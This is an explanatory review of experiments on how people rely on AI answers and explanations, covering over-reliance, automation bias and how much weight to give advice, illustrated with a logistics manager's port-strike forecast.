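Many people will judge an answer by whether its explanation sounds right, without opening the sources or redoing the arithmetic. To test how well this works, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers, vary what comes with each answer, and count how often people accept it. They call accepting a wrong answer over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance. An explanation that makes people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones has persuaded them without helping them tell which answers are right.

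### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on chatbot explanations described here, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 online volunteers eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. ChatGPT wrote the explanations. For each wrong answer, the researchers asked it why that answer was correct.

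| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more often with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible from the start.

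Explanations made participants more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. When there were no sources, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. That increase alone could be due to chance, but explanations also raised agreement with wrong answers when there were sources, from 68.2% to 76.9%. Explanations also made participants less curious about wrong answers, with 28% writing a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 65% when a wrong answer came with nothing else.

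Sources made people agree less with wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open any. Some of that difference may be because careful people open more links. The links in this experiment also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which a user can't assume.

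Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For the question about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts roughly half of the continent's people in Brazil. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. But Kim and colleagues hadn't added the contradictions deliberately, so the wrong answers to those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

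The researchers had also watched 16 people use ChatGPT itself. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. The researchers then had everyone try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. People changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, and in two of those ChatGPT had changed its own answer first. The sample is tiny, but the results give little reason to think that questioning the same chatbot further is a good way to find its mistakes.

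### What models know and what readers can tell

An explanation can leave out how uncertain the model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Some read ordinary explanations, and others read versions that differed in length and in how sure they sounded. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which the participants couldn't see.

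The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78 for the three models, where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the ordinary explanations managed only 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. Part of that overestimate comes from the design. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so people used to chatbots doing better would naturally guess too high. The choice of questions is a less convincing explanation for why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

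Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Across all three models, people's AUC, which measures how well they told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

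People did lower their estimates when an explanation began "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's token probability, and in those cases people's estimates were better calibrated and better at ranking the answers. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which one is right. A reliable warning would still be useful to the logistics manager, even without a better number, since she could phone the port or pay to keep her options open.

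### Explanations with no basis in the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested people who couldn't check the answers for themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and they earned a small bonus for each answer they judged correctly:

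| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Another model's case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Another model's case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted wrong answers 54% of the time with or without a reasoning trace, but traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points. These figures don't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The 15-point increase is about two standard errors. None of the changes for wrong answers is clearly more than chance,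 including the drop in acceptance with two-sided explanations, the paper's main proposed remedy.

Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which R1 had written while working on the problem. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, even though these had no connection with how R1 reached its answers. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written them after being given the answer and told to argue for it. Palod and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

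Feeling that you understand an explanation is poor evidence that it is informative. Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, added AI-written text to charts that explain an AI system's decisions. On a five-point scale, the 128 participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher with the text and their trust 0.26 points higher, and those with the least experience of such charts gained the most. These ratings can't show whether anyone became better at noticing a bad decision.

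### Doctors and experienced evaluators

Online volunteers may not care much about the answers. Kayser and colleagues instead tested 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images. The software suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. For some images it gave no explanation, and for others it gave a written explanation, a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, or both.

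The written explanations led to significant over-reliance. Adding the heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. This may be because a doctor can see at a glance whether the map highlights the part of the lung that the text describes.

Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. In one case, the software wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung and gave poor explanations, which helped participants notice the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but its explanations were factually good and misled participants into agreeing. In a third, the suggestion was right but the explanations were poor, and participants did worse than with no explanation. Judging an answer by the quality of its explanation works only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations.

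*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a more recent experiment from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, in which 228 experienced evaluators screened real entries to a competition for projects with a social benefit. These judgments had no definite right answer. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

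Recommendations without explanations improved the evaluators' decisions. With explanations, people followed the recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better than without AI. They were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, including entries that an expert panel thought should go through. The researchers attribute this to people reading the text instead of checking for themselves. Wright doesn't report how large these effects were, and the decisions were judged against the panel's opinion, which could be wrong about which projects would succeed.

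### Fact-checking with ChatGPT, and arguments for both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of ChatGPT's explanations as an aid to fact-checking. Eighty online workers, in groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was right about 78% of the claims.

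| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The paragraphs and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's case for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the paragraphs and 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. Compared with the paragraphs, the explanation raised accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when ChatGPT was wrong, so it leads to more correct answers only if ChatGPT is right more than about 70% of the time. With a less accurate model, or on a harder subject, people would have done better with the paragraphs, despite the extra minute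 and a half.

The fall from 49% to 35% doesn't show the effect of the explanation alone, because the people who saw only the claim didn't see ChatGPT's verdict either. Some of them would presumably have followed a wrong verdict even without an explanation.

When Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to argue both sides (last row), people caught many more of its errors but benefited less from its right answers. ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim, for instance by claiming that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, when he ranked fifth.

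Whether this trade is worth making depends on how often the model is right. If two-sided explanations lower accuracy by x points when the model is right and raise it by y points when the model is wrong, they help overall only if the model is right less often than

y / (x + y).

In Si and colleagues' experiment, x was 14 and y was 21, which gives 60%. For Palod and colleagues' two kinds of written explanation, x was about 6 and y about 11, which gives 64%. Both studies were small, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it helps explain why the studies reached different conclusions. Palod and colleagues' AI was right half the time, so arguments for both sides raised overall accuracy. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. Based on the figures in the table, people there would have scored about 69% overall with arguments for both sides, below the 74% they got with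 the ordinary explanation.

Another approach is to change when people see an explanation. Earlier researchers made people wait before seeing it, so that they would think first. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, this reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but also of right advice. A system could also give supporting reasons only to users who distrust it, who are the most likely to reject good answers. This would avoid further encouraging people who already accept everything. However, it assumes that the distrust is a mistake, when a user may have a good reason for it, such as the system having missed a strike ballot.

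### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance. Across five experiments, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with about 80% accuracy. In some versions it also showed its route, and when the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall.

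On small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance. Following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a maze of that size.

When the AI gave the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as with no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

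Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In symbols, checking is worthwhile when

e × d × V > c,

where e is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal it, V is the value of correcting the mistake and c is the cost of the check. The highlighted route lowered c, the blue line also raised d, and the bonus raised V.

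This explains much of what the other experiments found. In Si and colleagues' study, when people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, which they could notice just by reading the text. Opening a web page takes more effort, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never did it. The extra hundred words in Steyvers and colleagues' long explanations did not make them easier to test.

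*LLM4Trust* (2026) is also consistent with this, but it is weak evidence. It reports that when 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's step-by-step reasoning, the reasoning improved accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. Step-by-step reasoning may well be easier to check than a paragraph of general reasons. But average accuracy also rises when people blindly follow a model that is usually right, so the result doesn't show that the volunteers caught any errors.

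The effort of checking can't account for cases where explanations make over-reliance worse. If a paragraph of reasons doesn't help people check an answer, they should accept wrong answers as often as they would without it, as they did with the written maze directions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, they accepted more. The most likely explanation is that fluent reasons lower the reader's estimate of e, the probability of an error, so a check seems less worthwhile. The maze directions had no such effect because a list of lefts and rights isn't persuasive, and Vasconcelos and colleagues also designed their experiments to keep differences in trust from affecting the results.

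On this account, an explanation can make checking both easier and seemingly unnecessary, and it reduces over-reliance when the first effect is stronger. This would explain why the maze results differ from the others, but none of these experiments varied the two effects separately.

### Why forecasts are harder to check

In a maze, the explanation can prove the answer, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall shows that the exit is right. No explanation can prove that the chance of a strike is 8%, because all three reasons can be true and the number can still be badly wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues say their results may not apply to tasks with no certain answer.

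The manager can check only the facts the forecast relies on, such as whether the talks have resumed, and this lowers d. A poor forecaster may give only accurate reasons, and a well-reasoned forecast can still turn out badly. In Liptay and colleagues' study, experts found serious reasoning errors in fewer than a fifth of an AI agent's worst forecasts. Some of the others were probably bad luck, but looking for faulty reasoning would not have warned a reader about most of the worst forecasts.

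Checking can still be worth her time. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the explanation contains an error as serious as the ones she found earlier, and that if it does, waiting would cost the firm $5,000 more on average than rerouting. If half an hour of checking has an even chance of finding the error, it is worth 0.25 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $625, which is probably far more than half an hour of her time costs. But if the three fluent reasons convince her that the chance of such an error is only one in a hundred, checking will seem worth only $25, and she may skip it.

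The form of an explanation affects how long it takes to check. "Strikes at this port are historically uncommon" could take a reader an hour, because she would first have to work out what it means. "10 of the last 50 contract disputes ended in a strike", with a link to the port authority's list, might take five minutes. She can ask the model to write its reasons in the second form. If it also puts the starting rate and weights on one line, a mistake in the multiplication is easy to see.

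It is less clear whether she should read the case for a closure alongside the model's reasons for 8%. The break-even of about 60% in Si and colleagues' results treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, whereas for the firm they aren't. Wrongly accepting "no strike" costs it $80,000 more than rerouting would have, and wrongly rejecting it wastes $20,000. If the manager responded to the two kinds of explanation as the fact-checkers did, the break-even would be the value of r, the chance that "no strike" is right, at which

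r × 0.14 × $20,000 = (1 − r) × 0.21 × $80,000.

This gives about 86%. Reading both sides would therefore save more than it cost if the true chance of a strike was above 14%, but not if it was 8%. Judging a trivia claim isn't the same as judging a forecast, so the 14% is only a rough guide. But the calculation shows that asking for the opposite case can do harm, because a manager who finds it persuasive may reroute ships that were never in danger.

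### Older models and online volunteers

Most of these experiments used models that are now well out of date, and most of the participants were online volunteers:

| Study | Source of the explanations | Participants | AI answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 80 online workers | 78% |
| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, a small version of GPT-4o | 301 online volunteers | 50–63% |
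| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | 308 online volunteers | 50% |
| Palod and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 and V3, a small version of GPT-4o | 125 online volunteers | 50% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Simulated AI | 731 online volunteers | About 80% in most experiments |
| Kayser and colleagues | Purpose-built X-ray software | 85 doctors and medical students | 70% |

The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems, partly because of what the last column shows. Researchers need plenty of wrong answers to study, so they choose hard questions or control the error rate. Over-reliance does less damage when the AI is wrong one time in twenty than when it is wrong half the time. But people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one, so they may miss a larger share of those that occur.

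The participants' motives also differ from the manager's. The maze experiments suggest that people check more when more is at stake, and a $100,000 loss is a stronger incentive than 50 cents. But a stronger incentive may not be enough. The best-performing fifth of the doctors and medical students were paid double, yet written explanations still led the group to over-rely on the software. The experienced evaluators in the research that Wright describes also became more compliant when they saw written reasons.

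People will probably also tend to accept fluent explanations from newer models, because both professionals and volunteers did so in these experiments, and with several different models. The ways they caught errors may work less well. Si and colleagues' workers relied heavily on noticing when an explanation contradicted itself, and some of the contradictions were crude, such as a verdict of "false" followed by evidence that the claim was true. If newer models make fewer mistakes of that kind, their wrong answers will be harder to catch by reading alone.

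## Using the AI as a second opinion

The manager knows the port, and she had guessed a 30% chance of a closure before she asked the model. The model's 8% is therefore a second opinion. The two estimates are on opposite sides of her 20% threshold, so she has to decide how far to move her estimate toward the model's.

Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance towards the adviser's estimate that a person moves:

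weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (adviser's estimate − own estimate).

The weight runs from 0, if she ignored the advice, to 1, if she adopted it. If she settles on 19%, she has moved 11 of the 22 points between 30% and 8%, which is a weight of 0.5. Waiting then costs $19,000 on average, slightly less than the $20,000 cost of rerouting, so the firm should wait.

That calculation uses the 8% without correcting it. If she first corrects it to 23%, as she would for an overconfident model with a slope of 0.5, the same weight gives a final estimate of 26.5%. Waiting then costs $26,500 on average, so the firm should reroute. Her final estimate stays above the 20% threshold whatever weight from 0 to 1 she gives the corrected figure. If she used the uncorrected 8%, any weight above about 0.45 would put her below the threshold and change the decision.

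### Too little weight and too much

People often give advice too little weight. In *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009) studied how people revise a numerical estimate after seeing someone else's. People tended to choose one of the two estimates instead of averaging them, and most would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. The average weight a group gives to advice can hide this behaviour. If half the group ignores the advice and the other half adopts it, the average weight is 0.5, the same as if everyone had averaged the two estimates.

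Research on advice from algorithms has produced two findings that seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people tie a bonus to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a person, often themselves. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical advice under different labels. People moved further towards the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm than when it was attributed to other people.

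Logg and her colleagues' participants, by contrast, hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most were comparing it with other people's judgment. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Professionals who made forecasts in their work gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. An experienced manager with her own estimate may therefore neglect good advice, especially if she remembers the model giving a low probability to a strike that then happened.

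The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, gives a later example in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute automation bias to how people divide their attention. They found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to deal with. Time pressure probably makes this worse too.

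*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure and 90% on another, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave its predictions too little weight. The help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's prediction was highly certain. When the prediction was uncertain, it made the radiologists less accurate.

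Dratsch and colleagues found far too much reliance in a study that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
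|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, which would explain part of each gap, so the table doesn't show how much wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy compared with no suggestion. The run of ten correct suggestions may also have made them unusually trusting. Even so, the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong.

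A pathology experiment resembles the manager's problem more closely, because a change of mind mattered only if it crossed a threshold. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI across the 25% threshold, correctly 29 times and wrongly 38 times. Time pressure didn't make wrong changes more common, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate in those cases. The manager would be making the same kind of change if she moved from 30% to 19%.

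### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

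The result depended on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
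| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, for example, so they had little basis for overruling the AI, and their changes to its answers lowered accuracy by four points.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage,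 so some of the numbers may be wrong. The close match with the earlier, human-made analysis makes a large error less likely.

The comparison with the better of the two also slightly understates the value of combining them, because the researchers identify the better one after seeing the results. A firm has to choose in advance, and if it chooses wrongly, it may do worse than if it had combined them.

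People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 study and found that most experiments overlooked ways of helping people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in experiments that gave people this feedback. The evidence is tentative because the experiments differed in other ways too, but it is still a reason for the firm to record what happened after each forecast, since the manager can't learn when to overrule the model if she never sees the results.

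### Trials with physicians

Randomised trials of physicians using language models mostly follow the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that access to the model made no significant difference, although the model alone did much better than the physicians without it.

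*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a physician. The model analysed the case, compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised both sets. One group of physicians saw its analysis before they answered, and the other answered first.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician recorded an answer, saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their own. The AI's score in the last row below follows from their counts of who was right in each case:

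| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physician-first group scored 75% on average before seeing the AI's analysis. Some of their improvement could therefore have come just from looking at the case again. The difference between the AI's 87% and the physicians' scores with its help could also be due to chance.

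In Chanda and colleagues' data, the physicians changed 110 of their 736 answers from wrong to right after seeing the AI's advice, and 23 from right to wrong. But in the 219 cases where only the physician or only the AI was right at first, the AI was right 78% of the time and the physicians' final answers were right only 64% of the time, so they would have done better by always adopting the AI's answer.

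When the cited sources didn't seem to support the AI's wrong answer, participants kept their own right answer 23 times out of 25. When a source did seem to support it, they kept their own only 8 times out of 23. Some may have thought the source supported the AI's answer because that answer had already convinced them.

Most of these cases come from written tests. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports on simulated consultations, which are a little closer to practice. Physicians' suggested diagnoses included the right one in 65% of consultations without AI help and 75% with it.

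### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects physicians from bad advice. After a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

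Those physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, they scored about 28 points lower on those. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. Physicians in the trial had taken a course and were free to ignore the AI, but that wasn't enough to make them catch its errors.

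A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning on 72 trained physicians. All of them received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the warning, which showed ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three models of other families. The physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

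The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The warning might also work less well in ordinary use. The researchers planted the errors in the trial, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If ChatGPT missed a diagnosis because the case was misleading, the other models could easily miss it too, which would produce a green light.

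### Advice on forecasts and probabilities

In those trials, the physicians gave diagnoses. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested advice on forecasts. They had 991 people answer six questions about the end of 2023, such as how many commercial flights would be operating worldwide on 31 December. Everyone could consult a chatbot, which was one of three kinds:

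- GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to follow superforecasters' methods.
- The same model, with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates.
- An older, weaker model, with instructions not to give forecasts.

On average, people with the careful assistant made errors 24% smaller than those with the weaker model, and people with the overconfident assistant made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, had a large effect on the result. Without it, errors were 41% smaller with the careful assistant and 29% smaller with the overconfident one.

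The overconfident assistant gave poor forecasts. When the researchers asked it directly how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that December, its figure was nearly six times too high. It probably helped people because most have little idea of such quantities and they could enter any number. If someone's own guess is a hundred times too high, a figure that is six times too high is much closer.

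This doesn't apply well to the port, because a probability can't be above 100% and the manager already has a sensible estimate. If an overconfident model gave 2%, averaging it with her 30% would give 16%, and the firm would wait. If her 30% was right, the advice would have cost the firm $10,000 on average.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested whether seeing an AI's probabilities changes the way people judge probabilities on their own. In the study, 300 people with no medical training estimated the chance that a white blood cell was an immature type that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with the right answers, then with an AI's predictions, and then took a test with neither. The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated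 and mostly close to 0 or 100%. The third saw only its classifications.

Only the people who had seen the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The slope needed to correct their estimates in the log-odds rule rose from 0.29 to 0.55, where 1 means no correction. Before they saw the AI's probabilities, when they said 90%, the true chance was about two-thirds. Afterwards it was slightly over three-quarters.

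They improved mostly by making all their estimates less extreme, as the AI's were, and not by learning which cells were hard to classify. Their ability to tell the two types apart improved no more than the other groups' did. Making less extreme estimates helped because they had been overconfident, but the same habit would harm someone who was already well calibrated or too cautious.

Seeing an AI's estimates may also make people's own estimates worse. The study cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence moved towards an AI's average confidence, and most of those who were already overconfident became worse calibrated. A manager who reads overconfident forecasts every week might start making more extreme estimates herself. However, this risk is uncertain, because the people in the cell experiment who saw the corrected, near-certain probabilities became no worse.

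### When the two opinions aren't independent

When one source is more accurate than the other, shared errors can make the average worse than the better source alone. Suppose the manager's estimates are typically 15 points from the true chance and the model's are 10 points from it, with neither consistently too high or too low. If r is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

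√[(15² + 10² + 2 × r × 15 × 10) / 4].

If the two errors are independent (r = 0), the average has a typical error of 9.0 points, which is better than the model alone. If their correlation is 0.5, the typical error rises to 10.9 points, and the manager would do better to adopt the model's estimate. This may be one reason why combinations in the experiments so often did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two.

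Chanda and colleagues' counts suggest that people and AI are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would predict. The physicians were initially wrong in 29% of the 736 cases and the AI in 12.5%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 27 cases, but both were wrong in 44. Some cases were probably hard for both. For the port, the manager and the model may have both drawn on the same news report that talks had resumed. If the report is wrong, both estimates are too low, and their average will be too low as well.

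The model may also have seen the manager's estimate. In Everett and colleagues' physician-first group, the physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case. According to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. But in a sample of 29 of these cases, the list from that analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model hadn't seen any answers, its list included all three of a comparable physician's diagnoses only 3% of the time.

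A similar shift could change the manager's decision. Suppose the model would give 8% on its own, but gives 19% after she mentions her 30%. She averages the 19% with her 30%, gets 24.5% and reroutes. She thinks she has given the model's estimate half the weight, but she has moved only a quarter of the way from 30% to 8%.

This is another reason to leave her own estimate out of the prompt. But the facts she knows, such as that the union has called a strike ballot, belong in the briefing. The two estimates will then share more evidence, so averaging them will cancel fewer errors, but the model's estimate should be better. If the briefing contains everything she knows, she also has less reason to give her own estimate much weight.

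### Choosing a procedure

The trials don't show that people give more accurate final answers when they follow the usual advice to record their own estimate before looking at the AI's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points higher overall than those who answered first, a difference that could be chance. They also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is probably a real difference. The AI did better than physicians working alone, so being drawn towards its answers may have helped them. When physicians answered first, their answers influenced the AI's, so the trial doesn't show how well that order works when the AI can't see the physician's view.

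The manager still has good reasons to write down her 30% before she sees the model's answer. If she reads the model's 8% first, her own estimate may come out at 12%, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Without a written estimate, she also can't work out how much weight she gave the model, or later compare her track record with the model's.

If the manager averages the estimates by a fixed rule, she doesn't have to decide case by case which one to trust, a judgment that both the 227 radiologists and Chanda and colleagues' physicians made badly. Soll and Larrick's results support averaging for numerical estimates, but none of the trials with physicians tested it. Equal weights are reasonable when she has no evidence about which source is better, but if the model has clearly been more accurate on similar questions, its estimate should get more weight. She should correct the model's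 estimate before averaging, because doing so changed the decision in the port example.

The manager can save time by reviewing only the disagreements that could change the decision. Any average of two estimates lies between them, so if both are on the same side of the threshold, the choice of weight doesn't affect the decision. She can ignore a gap between 30% and 70%, since the firm would reroute in either case. Estimates of 18% and 22% fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so she has to choose between them, though a mistake there would cost the firm little. This procedure misses errors the two sources share, so she should occasionally check a case where they agree.

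When the estimates do fall on opposite sides, the manager should look for the reason before averaging them. If her 30% reflects the strike ballot and the briefing didn't mention it, she should add it and ask the model again in a new chat. Averaging would give the ballot only half its proper weight. If the model found something she didn't know, such as a signed contract extension, she should revise her own estimate.

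If she can't find the reason by the evening, she can use the rule. Her earlier compromise between the original 8% and the corrected 23% was 15.5%. Averaging this with her own 30% gives 22.75%, so waiting would cost $22,750 on average, only $2,750 more than rerouting, and the firm should reroute. But this result depends on her own estimate. If ports she puts at 30% had closed only 20% of the time, the adjusted average would be 17.75% and the firm should wait.

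## When a track record is enough and when reasons are owed

Part of the manager's 22.75% comes from a model whose reasoning she can't fully see. If the firm's owners ask why she spent $20,000 on rerouting, she can show them her arithmetic but can't explain how the model arrived at 8%. Some people think an estimate needs no explanation if its source has a good enough track record. Others think nobody should act on a number they can't explain, at least when the stakes are high or the consequences fall on someone else.

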